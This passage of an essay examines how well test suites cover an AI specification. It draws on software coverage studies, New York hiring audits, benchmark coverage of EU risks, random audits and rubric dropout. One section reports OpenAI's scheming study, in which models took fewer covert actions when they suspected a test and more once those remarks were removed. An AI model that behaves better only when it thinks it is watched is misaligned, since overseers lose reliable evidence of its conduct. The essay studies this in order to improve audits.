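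The average over a whole suite is much more precise. With 596 prompts and a compliance rate of 87 percent, its standard error is about 1.4 points. This makes OpenAI's suite reasonable for comparing models overall but poor for judging a single clause. Guo and Wolfe accept this limitation, calling the suite a "low-resolution" view, and say that OpenAI has more detailed evaluations of particular issues.

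These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, which probably overstates how much evidence they provide. If all three prompts for clause 1 are messages from a supposed spouse, the assistant may well refuse all of them or none. In that case, three prompts provide little more evidence than one, and the chance that an assistant with 70 percent compliance passes all three is closer to 70 percent than to 34. A few prompts about different situations can provide more evidence than dozens of paraphrases.

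### Severity, context and conflict

Counting clauses gives each the same weight, although some violations do much more harm than others. Suppose the shop considers an unauthorized change to an order, which clause 9 prohibits, ten times as bad as breaking any other clause. If clause 9 has a weight of 10 and the other nine clauses have a weight of 1 each, the six tested clauses make up 6 of 19, so coverage falls from 60 percent to 32 percent.

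Weighting clauses by how often they apply can conflict with weighting them by the harm a violation does. Suppose that in 1,000 chats, clause 7 (admitting uncertainty) applies 300 times and clause 1 (protecting personal data) twice. At 60 percent compliance, the assistant breaks clause 7 in 120 of those chats. It may go for months without breaking clause 1, but one leaked address could do more harm than all 120 delivery dates stated with too much confidence. No single weighting settles how to balance frequency against harm, so the shop would do better to publish results by clause, with an estimate of how often each one applies.

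A clause can also have a good test in one setting and none in others. If the shop's customers write in three languages and have both short and long chats, its ten clauses give 60 combinations of clause, language and length. Testing six clauses in short English chats covers six of those combinations, or 10 percent. The shop doesn't need to test all 60, because an assistant that protects addresses in English probably does so in German too. But good behavior doesn't always carry over to a new setting. Zhang and colleagues' trained models behaved much worse with reasoning switched off.

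A test suite can cover two clauses and still miss a conflict between them. The shop tests clause 2, on stating the refund rule correctly, and clause 6, on keeping replies under 150 words. The assistant might pass both tests and still struggle with a customer who wants to return a damaged sofa, bought in a sale and already assembled, if a correct answer takes 200 words. Ten clauses form 45 pairs, and 225 clauses form 25,200. Most of these pairs never conflict, so testing them all would be wasteful. But the 2026 audit of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found that most of the remaining violations involved competing instructions, and developers could at least list the likely conflicts and write prompts for those.

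### What software engineers learned about coverage

Software engineers have long used a similar percentage called code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run. Coverage is useful because a test can't find a bug in code it never runs. Regulators require high coverage for the most critical software in aircraft.

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) examines whether coverage predicts how well tests work. The researchers built 31,000 test suites for five Java programs by randomly selecting from the tests their programmers had written. They planted small errors in the programs, such as a reversed condition, and measured the share that each suite caught. Coverage initially seemed to predict this share very well, with a rank correlation between 0.81 and 0.95 in every program.

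But suites with higher coverage also contained more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and effectiveness became low to moderate. It dropped from at least 0.80 to roughly zero in Joda Time, a date-handling library, but stayed between 0.46 and 0.85 in Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. Stricter definitions of coverage, which require tests to try more combinations of conditions, predicted effectiveness no better. They concluded that low coverage is a useful warning but that high coverage should not be a target.

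This result does not prove that coverage is useless, though some programmers read it that way. *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* (2015), a reply by a researcher who works with planted errors, points out that coverage did track effectiveness strongly before the adjustment for suite size. Eight of the twelve studies that Inozemtseva and Holmes reviewed had also found some relationship independent of size. In a few of those studies, it appeared only at very high coverage, which Inozemtseva and Holmes's own random suites rarely reached. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), including Holmes, revisited the role of size and proposed a way to estimate how well a set of test goals represents a given fault. That estimate seems closer to what a developer needs to know than the share of goals met.

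Whether to adjust for the size of the test suite depends on what the developer is deciding. If the developer writes 100 new prompts for clauses 7 and 8, coverage rises and the suite almost certainly improves. With a fixed budget of 300 prompts, the developer can put 50 on each of six clauses or 30 on each of ten. Testing all ten raises coverage from 60 to 100 percent but makes the result for each clause less precise. That may still be a good trade, but readers can't tell from the percentage alone that the developer made it.

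Coverage becomes a worse guide when people write tests to raise it. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues (2015) automatically generated tests to meet coverage requirements for seven systems, including cockpit displays and an infusion pump, and compared them with equally large sets of random tests. On the four avionics systems, the tests generated for the three standard kinds of coverage usually caught fewer errors than the random ones. For the part of the pump that manages prescriptions, they also had a version with real faults. When they checked only its outputs, a median of 1.8 percent of the tests generated for the strictest standard requirement exposed a fault, compared with 27.3 percent of the random tests.

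The tool had done the minimum needed to meet the requirement. Its tests were short and left most inputs at their default values, so they ran the faulty code without the fault affecting anything visible. Random tests were longer and more varied. They did not always do better, because some systems react only to rare combinations of inputs. In a simulated spacecraft docking system, random tests found about 2 percent of the planted errors on average, and the generated tests found far more. Gay and colleagues also generated tests that had to make the code's effect reach something the tester can observe, and these mostly matched or beat random tests at finding planted errors.

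Language models now help write the prompts for specification tests, so the same thing could happen there. A model asked to cover clause 3, about answering in the customer's language, might write "Where is my order?" in Spanish, which almost any assistant would answer in Spanish. A Spanish question with a long English product description pasted into it would be more useful. OpenAI's manual review of every prompt gives some protection against prompts that count as coverage but test little.

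Gay and colleagues had better results when they used coverage as a supplement. They generated random tests, then kept a subset that met the coverage requirement. On some systems, these subsets caught up to about 13 percent more errors than random sets of the same size, and the method rarely made results worse. For a specification, the equivalent would be to start with a varied collection of realistic conversations, find the clauses that none of them test, and write prompts for those.

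Many of the real faults in the infusion pump were omissions, where the programmers had forgotten a feature or the requirements had not addressed a case. Code coverage can't detect missing code. Similarly, the shop's specification has no clause about warning customers that a tall bookcase must be fixed to the wall. The shop could test all ten clauses thoroughly and report 100 percent coverage while its assistant gave dangerous advice about assembly.

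Training a model on a failed test can change its compliance with untested clauses. Software is easier in this respect, because fixing a bug that a test has found leaves most of the untested code unchanged.

### New York's audits of hiring software

A law can also require a test that covers only part of what the law is meant to protect. New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen job candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The audit must include the tool's effects by sex, race and ethnicity, which large employers already report to the federal government. Employers must publish a summary of the audit.

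The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies the calculation. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 52 percent of white applicants and 44 percent of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is about 0.85. US regulators generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the city's law sets no threshold and doesn't require an employer to act on the result.

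City law bans job discrimination on many more grounds than these. The New York City Commission on Human Rights (2025) lists 21, including age, disability, pregnancy, caregiver status and criminal record. An audit can therefore report every required ratio without checking whether the tool rejects older or disabled applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) uses the term "disparate impact audits" instead of "bias audits" because these reports measure one type of bias against a few groups.

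Auditors may check more than the law requires. But Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first sixteen months, and nearly every one reported results only for the required categories. One vendor nonetheless wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases".

Coverage was incomplete even within the required categories, because the rules let auditors omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, though they must still publish its selection rate. In the city's worked example, the lowest ratio for any race is 0.84, and the ratio for women is 0.979. Only the breakdown by both sex and race contains a ratio below 0.8, for Native American women, 7 of whom were selected out of 17. They make up less than 1 percent of the applicants, so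 an auditor could leave that ratio out. With so few people, the low ratio could also easily be due to chance, as could a result based on three prompts for a clause.

Some audits did not use data about real applicants. An auditor may use test data if an employer has too little data, and at least one audit used a random-number generator to score invented applicants. An audit like that reports a figure for every group but provides no evidence about the tool.

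The audits also had missing data: 83 percent lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the same kind of bounds for these applicants as those for the shop's untested clauses. Suppose a tool selected 50 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and another 100 applicants did not state their race. If all of those belonged to the group, its true selection rate could be anywhere from 25 percent (none of them selected) to 75 percent (all of them selected). Calculated this way, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues note that this is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to come from a single group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28 percent. As with the shop, most of the uncertainty came from assumptions about the unmeasured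 part.

It is unclear whether the audits have led to worse treatment of the groups they leave out. A vendor that adjusted its tool to equalize selection rates by sex and race could widen a gap by age, and the audits wouldn't show this because they don't cover age. The law may also have put too little pressure on vendors to have much effect. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", as the law firm DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

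### Benchmarks and the EU's list of risks

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists model capabilities and tendencies that developers should consider when assessing risks. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (*Bench-2-CoP*, 2025) checked how far six public benchmarks cover that list. They had a language model label 194,955 questions by which of 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies each one tests. Before that, they compared the model's labels with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions.

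Seventeen of the 22 items had at least one question. By the definition of clause coverage, the benchmarks therefore cover 77 percent of the list. But the questions are very unevenly spread:

| Capability or tendency | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state false things as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
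| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Replicating or improving itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

The three largest items account for about 93 percent of the labels. The other two items with no questions are collusion and conflict with other AI systems.

Some of this coverage is also incidental. Most of the questions about hallucination come from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The labels there treat any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, which confuses not knowing something with making it up. Prandi and colleagues linked 844 questions to the risk of losing control of a model, but 813 of them are labeled "misalignment", and most of those test whether a model knows the ethical theories in philosophy exams. Gay's *To Call, or Not to Call* describes something similar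 in software, where automated test generators favor the quick gains from tests that reach one piece of code through another.

The zeros in this study are more informative than the percentages. Risks don't need equal shares of the questions, and 31 excellent questions about cyberattacks could be more useful than thousands of trivia questions. MMLU alone supplies 59 percent of the collection, so almost any specialized topic looks small by comparison. But a zero means that these benchmarks provide no evidence on that item.

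Even the zeros apply only to six benchmarks in 2025. Prandi and colleagues excluded benchmarks of coding skill, and they acknowledge that developers also commission specialized evaluations, often confidentially. For example, OpenAI's tests of whether GPT-6 Astra tries to get around a safety reviewer directly concern human oversight. The study is therefore good evidence that a developer can't satisfy the EU code with popular benchmarks alone, but it doesn't establish the full range of what developers test.

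The list of risks is selective too. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), the code recognizes risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. But it names only four specific risks, which make almost no reference to fundamental rights: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer could test all four thoroughly and truthfully report full coverage while learning little about whether its model discriminates.

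### What to report beside the percentage

A coverage percentage is still worth publishing, since a low one shows that much of the specification has no test. To make a high one meaningful, a developer should also say how it chose the tested clauses. It could reach 60 percent coverage by testing the clauses that are easiest to test, those its models have violated before, or a random sample, but only the random sample gives a fair estimate of how well a model follows the untested clauses.

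The developer should also report which of the tested clauses were training targets, how many prompts tested each clause, and what languages, lengths and kinds of task those prompts covered. With 50 independent prompts and a compliance rate of 95 percent, the margin of error for one clause is about six percentage points. With three prompts, the result for a single clause is very weak evidence, and the developer should group it with results for other clauses or leave it out.

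Finally, the developer should report the change since the last version, using only tests run on both versions. It should report new tests on a separate line, so that adding a test for a weak clause doesn't make the model look worse than before. If the list of clauses has changed, the developer should also recalculate the old coverage figure using the new list.

The shop could fit all of this into a short paragraph:

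> Tests cover six of our ten clauses. We chose the six that were easiest to check, and we trained the assistant on all of them. We test each one with 50 prompts, all short chats in English. Compliance with these clauses has risen from 80 to 95 percent since the last version. We have not measured the other four, so average compliance across all ten could be from 57 to 97 percent.

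## Choosing clauses to test by random sampling

A developer that can't test every clause can choose some at random in two ways. In a random audit, someone secretly draws a few clauses after training and tests the finished model on them, which can reveal neglect or decline in clauses that had no test before. In training with random rewards, the developer changes at every step which requirements earn a reward, so that the model can't specialize in a fixed list. This second method works only for requirements that already have tests.

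### What a random audit can find

Suppose a specification has N clauses, compliance with m of them has fallen, and an auditor tests k clauses chosen at random. The chance that the draw includes at least one of the degraded clauses is

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible draws that miss every degraded clause. With 200 clauses, 20 of them degraded, an auditor who tests 20 has an 89 percent chance of drawing at least one.

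Sampling a degraded clause helps only if the test detects the problem. The table gives the chance of detecting at least one degraded clause when the auditor tests 20 of the 200 clauses.

| Degraded clauses | Tests never miss | Tests catch 80% | Tests catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 89% | 82% | 65% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% | 23% |
| 1 | 10% | 8% | 5% |

A random audit is therefore likely to detect widespread decline but likely to miss a single bad clause. Testing 50 clauses instead of 20 raises the values in the first column to more than 99 percent, 77 percent and 25 percent.

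A test needs 80 prompts per clause to catch a fall from 80 to 60 percent four times out of five. Testing all 200 clauses that thoroughly would take 16,000 prompts, while testing 20 takes 1,600, which is still almost three times as many as OpenAI's whole public suite contains.

Tests like these also raise a false alarm about 5 percent of the time. If the auditor tests 20 clauses and none has degraded, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent, so an alarm alone is very weak evidence of degradation. The auditor can retest every flagged clause with new prompts and count only those that fail twice. This lowers the chance of at least one false alarm to about 5 percent, but it also lowers the chance of catching at least one of 20 degraded clauses from 82 to 74 percent.

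A random draw also gives a fair estimate of average compliance. Suppose a developer has tests for 120 of its 200 clauses. With those results alone, average compliance with the whole specification could fall anywhere in a 40-point range. If the auditor draws 20 of the 80 untested clauses, and compliance typically varies by about 20 points between clauses, the range shrinks to about seven points. This estimate may be the most useful result of the audit, because it doesn't depend on finding a particular failure.

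The furniture shop would gain little from sampling, since it has only four untested clauses and could try to write tests for all of them. Sampling makes more sense for specifications as long as OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

### When secrecy deters neglect

A developer that expects an audit might take more care over its untested clauses, depending on the odds of being caught. In *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2004) analyzes this effect for police trying to stop drivers from speeding, then applies the result to exams.

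Suppose there are Z miles of road and G police officers, each of whom can watch one mile. Speeding is worth V per mile to a driver, and the fine is K. If the police keep their locations secret, the expected fine on any mile is KG/Z. Drivers speed everywhere if this is less than V and nowhere if it is more. If the police announce their locations, drivers slow down on those G miles and speed on the rest. Secrecy is therefore better only if KG/Z is greater than V. If it is less, secrecy deters nobody, so announcing the locations is better.

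In a specification, the clauses correspond to the miles and the tests to the officers. Suppose a developer saves one unit, perhaps a week of staff time, by neglecting a clause and loses five units if it is caught.

| Policy | Expected penalty for neglecting a clause | Clauses the developer looks after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tests, drawn secretly from all 200 clauses | 0.50 | None |
| 20 tests, announced | 5 if on the list, otherwise 0 | 20 |
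| 20 tests, drawn secretly from an announced list of 90 | 1.11 if on the list, otherwise 0 | 90 |
| 50 tests, drawn secretly from all 200 clauses | 1.25 | 200 |

With these numbers, a secret draw from the whole specification needs more than 40 tests to deter neglect. The third row uses Lazear's more general model, in which the examiner announces which topics could come up but not which ones will. The California Highway Patrol did something similar on the July 4 weekend of 2004, when it announced that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of one highway. An auditor with a small budget can protect many more clauses by announcing which ones could be tested than by announcing the exact tests, but the developer then knows that it can safely ignore the other 110.

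The calculation changes if some clauses are harder to follow than others. In one of Lazear's examples, an exam has 10 questions about 100 items, each wrong answer carries a penalty of 0.5, and learning an item takes between 0 and 1 units of effort on the same scale. If most items are easy to learn, his figures imply that students learn almost 10 items when the questions are secret and 7.5 when the teacher announces them. If most are hard, students learn 0.25 items when the questions are secret and 2.5 when they are announced. This is a problem for random audits, because the clauses that developers leave untested are often the hard ones. An auditor might do better to announce tests of those clauses and sample the rest in secret.

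Errors in the tests also weaken deterrence. If tests catch neglect only 80 percent of the time, the expected penalty with 50 secret tests falls from 1.25 to 1.00, which is only just enough to deter neglect. If they also fail 5 percent of the clauses the developer did look after, neglecting a clause adds just 0.94 to the expected penalty, which is too little to deter it.

However, a secret audit can be worthwhile even if it deters nobody. Lazear finds that when there are too few tax auditors for secret audits to deter cheating, announcing what will be checked prevents more fraud, but secret audits raise more money because they catch and fine cheats. Similarly, 20 secret tests may be too few to make a developer work on its untested clauses but enough to show that it has neglected them.

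The penalty deters only the developer, because a model in training earns the same rewards whether or not an auditor will test clause 7 next month. The threat of an audit changes the model only if it leads people to write better training data, add tests or stop training earlier. The threat also can't deter a developer from causing declines it doesn't know about. Lazear assumes that learning one item doesn't make another easier or harder to learn, and concedes that this is unrealistic. With a language model, work on one clause can reduce compliance with another without anyone noticing, so the developer needs the audit's results to find the decline.

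### Keeping the draw unpredictable

Secrecy is useless if the developer can guess what the auditor will test. In the United States, for example, many air pollution monitors ran for years only every sixth day, on dates the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published in advance. Monitoring a site on this schedule cost about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. Random dates would have been harder to administer because technicians had to visit the sites to collect filters.

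Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution around these monitors on the days they were on and off. Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The gap was more than 7 percent when a county's recent pollution had been close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had been good. Sites with daily monitoring showed no such pattern, and the gap disappeared when a monitor closed.

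Local governments may have played a part. On days when the monitors were running, cities were 10 percent more likely to issue a public warning asking people to pollute less. Zou also found that pollution fell on monitored days and saw no sign that it moved to other days. This suggests that the schedule caused neglect of unmonitored days relative to monitored ones, but did not make the air on unmonitored days worse.

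A later government study partly supports this concern. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that pollution was about 9 percent higher when monitors on a one-day-in-three schedule were off, but its analysis of the one-day-in-six monitors that Zou had studied was inconclusive. It also found that pollution was about 4 percent higher when daily monitors were off. This is consistent with Zou's work, because daily monitors are off only when something interrupts them, and local agencies may schedule maintenance for days when they expect bad air. The inspector general did not accuse any site of cheating, and the EPA said that its own analyses did not support the findings.

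The EPA stopped publishing the schedule in December 2024. Cheating is now harder but still possible, because anyone who watches a monitor for a couple of weeks can work out that it runs every third day. An auditor who tested one-tenth of a specification's clauses at each release, in a fixed rotation, would have the same problem even if the list were secret, because the developer could look up which clauses had not been tested recently and work on those.

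The safest time to draw the clauses is after the developer has finalized the version it plans to release. To prove that nobody rigged the draw, the auditor could use a public random number, such as the result of a lottery held after the version is final. The developer could still train on the drawn clauses, but that would change the model and should trigger a new draw.

Even when clauses are chosen at random, a model can recognize that it is being tested. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), researchers trained two models to reason about a rule against covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. But the models often remarked in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. The Decoder's *Study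 cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks and less common when they added them. At least part of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

If a model follows all its clauses better when it suspects a test, testing a random sample of them will overstate how well it follows the full set. Replaying real conversations should help, since they come from ordinary use and look like it. OpenAI did this with its staff's coding tasks. But many clauses rarely apply. If clause 1, on protecting personal data, comes up in 2 of every 1,000 of the shop's chats, the auditor would have to search about 40,000 chats to find 80 relevant ones.

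### What happens after a clause is revealed

A clause that fails an audit will probably become a training target, so it is no longer held out. The auditor can test it again with new prompts to see whether the fix worked, but should report that result separately and draw other clauses for the next audit. If each audit reveals 20 clauses, a specification with 200 will have no unrevealed clauses left after ten audits. A developer might also lose interest in a clause after its audit, much as British clinics recorded less of some kinds of care once the payments for them stopped.

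Held-out clauses can become less reliable as tests even if nobody trains on them, because developers may use the scores to choose which model to release. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, all of which follow a held-out clause 80 percent of the time. It tests each version with 50 prompts and releases the one with the best score. By luck alone, that version will score about 90 percent, 10 points too high, even though it follows the clause no better than the others.

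Statisticians have the same problem whenever they check many ideas against one set of held-out data. In 2015, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to make such data last longer. A program compares each result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. The analyst sees only the training result unless the two differ by more than a certain amount, in which case the analyst sees the held-out result with some random noise added. The analyst learns little about the held-out data each time, so it stays useful for many more questions.

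An auditor could borrow this idea by telling the developer only whether scores on the drawn clauses are more than, say, ten points below scores on the clauses it trains on. The mathematical guarantees would not fully apply, because they depend on large samples and 20 clauses is a small one. Withholding detailed results also has a drawback, since a developer can't fix a failure that nobody has identified. If the shop's auditor found that the assistant was changing orders without asking, the auditor should tell the developer at once and accept that clause 9 can no longer be held out.

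### Severe clauses and clauses without good tests

Choosing 20 of 200 clauses at random leaves any particular clause untested nine times out of ten. That is acceptable for clause 10, on mentioning past orders, but not for clause 1, where a single failure could put a customer in danger. The auditor should always test the most serious clauses and sample only from the rest.

Always testing the severe clauses leaves fewer tests for the random sample. Suppose the auditor always tests 10 severe clauses and draws another 10 at random from the remaining 190. If 20 of those 190 have degraded, the chance of drawing at least one is 68 percent, compared with 89 percent if all 20 tests were drawn at random from all 200 clauses. The developer also knows which clauses are always tested and can train on them. This matters less for severe clauses, because the main aim is to make sure the model follows them,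 and the auditor can still keep the prompts secret.

Random sampling can also select clauses that nobody knows how to test, such as clause 8, on angry customers, where the shop's staff disagree about what makes a good answer. The auditor will be tempted to replace such a clause with one that is easier to test, but if auditors do this every time, the sample will have the same bias as an ordinary test suite.

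It would be better to keep the clause and report what happened. The auditor could ask several people to grade the same replies and publish how often they disagreed. If even that fails, the auditor can record the clause as untestable. If 5 of 20 drawn clauses are untestable, roughly a quarter of the specification probably has no workable test, though with so small a sample the true share could easily be a tenth or nearly a half. More spending on tests won't help with that part of the specification, but clearer wording might.

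### Changing which criteria earn a reward

Training can also use random sampling. *Rubric Dropout*, the main experiment on this, trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions with long rubrics. At each training step, it removed a random share of the criteria from each rubric, always keeping at least three, and rewarded replies according to the rest. All 16 replies to a prompt were scored on the same criteria, because the training algorithm compares those replies with one another.

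Sampling criteria at random is meant to make a rubric harder to exploit than a fixed one. If "well-organized" earns points on every prompt, a model can learn to open its answers with a tidy list whatever the question. If the rubric often omits that criterion, the habit earns points less reliably.

GPT-4o-mini judged the replies during training. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much, graded replies to questions from other benchmarks. These are Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

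| Share of criteria removed | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Removing half the criteria raised the late scores by 2.0 points in medicine (before rounding) and 7.0 in science. Peak scores barely changed in medicine and rose slightly in science, so dropout mostly helped by slowing the decline after the peak. By step 600, the science score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. A developer who could stop training at the peak would gain much less from dropout, but finding the peak requires a better judge than the one used for training.

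The gain in medicine could be due to chance. The researchers trained most configurations only once, but in medicine they trained the 4-billion-parameter model twice with the same dropout setting. Its late scores were 26.2 and 23.1, a difference of 3.1 points, which is larger than the 2.0 points the bigger model gained. The science result is more convincing because dropout helped there at all three model sizes and both dropout rates.

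Too much dropout can lower the score. In medicine, removing 60 percent of the criteria gave a late score of 27.7, slightly worse than removing none. The researchers suspect that the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best distinguished one reply from another lowered the score further, to 27.0.

Rubrics often state the same requirement several times, which makes dropout less effective. One medical rubric, about an elbow injury in small children, has three criteria about how rare the injury becomes after a certain age. If each has an even chance of removal, all three are removed together only one time in eight, and otherwise at least one still rewards the same content. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, so the whole requirement disappears half the time.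 For the 8-billion-parameter model, this added another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the reported gain in medicine was 2.8 points, but this was calculated from only the second run of each method. In the first runs, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

Neither version corrects the judge's errors. With half the criteria removed during training, GPT-4o-mini gave credit at step 600 for 37.9 percent of the medical criteria that the stronger judge marked as unmet, compared with 41.5 percent without dropout. In science, the figure was 34.7 percent with dropout and 43.4 percent without.

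Dropout also can't protect a requirement that was never in the rubric. If the shop rewards a random three of its six tested clauses at each step, clause 7 is never chosen, because it has no test. Clause 6 still rewards short replies half the time, and no test rewards the assistant for admitting that a delivery date is a guess. The assistant therefore still has an incentive to leave out that admission, though the incentive may be weaker or less steady.

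A developer with tests for its whole specification should first set aside a random group of clauses for auditing, then rotate the rewards among the others. If it rotated the rewards among all 200 clauses, every clause would be a training target, and the developer couldn't measure how the model behaves on untrained clauses. It should probably also keep the severe clauses in the reward at every step. The researchers suggest this exemption from rotation for criteria that must never be dropped, but they haven't tried it.

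### China's random draw of questions

China already uses random draws to test AI services. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is national standard GB/T 45654-2025, from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect in November 2025 and builds on TC260's technical document *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The new standard lists 31 types of risk, including incitement to subvert the state, age discrimination and violations of privacy.

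Its reference method for assessment starts with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated at least once a month. The bank must include at least 50 questions for each of 17 risk types and at least 20 for each of the other 14. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be free of all the listed risks.

This method samples questions, not clauses. When an assessor draws half the bank, even a risk type with only 20 questions will contribute about 10, so practically every test covers every type, and a provider can't count on privacy, for example, being left out. Random selection and the monthly updates make the exact questions harder to memorize, but random selection doesn't measure how a model behaves on risks outside the list.

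The 90 percent threshold also lets good results on some risks make up for bad ones on others. Suppose a bank has exactly 2,000 questions, and nine of the risk types have 20 each. If a model failed all 180 of those questions and passed everything else, its expected score would still be 91 percent. A minimum score for each risk type would prevent this.

The standard handles refusals better. The assessor draws at least 300 questions the model should refuse and at least 300 it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, religion and gender. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second. A provider therefore can't pass by making the model refuse more of everything, which is how some models in the training experiments improved their scores.

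The standard also suggests optimizing the model on a bank of risky questions and then testing it again. This bank has a different name from the assessment bank, so the two are presumably separate. If they contained the same questions, random sampling would provide little protection, because the model could have trained on every question that might come up.

### Who could hold the draw

A developer could run a random audit itself by having a team with no part in training draw the clauses. That may be enough to find problems, but outsiders would have to trust the developer not to draw again when it disliked the result. If an independent organization drew the clauses instead, it would need access to the finished model before release, a record of which clauses the developer trained on, a way to run tests without showing the developer's staff the prompts, and the right to publish what it finds.

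In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, office space, company hardware and about the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. That separation would help keep a random draw of clauses secret.

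METR's announced job is to assess risks, incidents and safety practices, so drawing clauses from the constitution would be a new task. Anthropic would also have to promise to keep its staff from seeing the assessors' prompts. The assessors use the company's hardware and tools, and staff who saw the prompts would know which clauses the assessors had drawn.

OpenAI's arrangement, announced a month later, divides the work more, with separate tasks for METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which is the task closest to a clause audit. Assessors can also get training and evaluation data where their task requires it, which would let them check whether OpenAI had trained on a clause or on close imitations of its tests.

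Critics think the access is too limited. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. For a random audit, the training records matter more than the messages, but conversations with staff could reveal that a team had been working on a clause under another name.

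The length of the assignment is another obstacle. Apollo's team of six will be at OpenAI for four months, according to the terms quoted in TheZvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. That is long enough for one audit, but comparing versions requires the same holder, or at least the same secret list, at the next release.

A clause audit could copy one rule from Apollo's terms. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Whoever draws the clauses for an audit would need a similar right to report that a developer asked it to skip a clause and to explain how skipping it limits the audit's conclusions.
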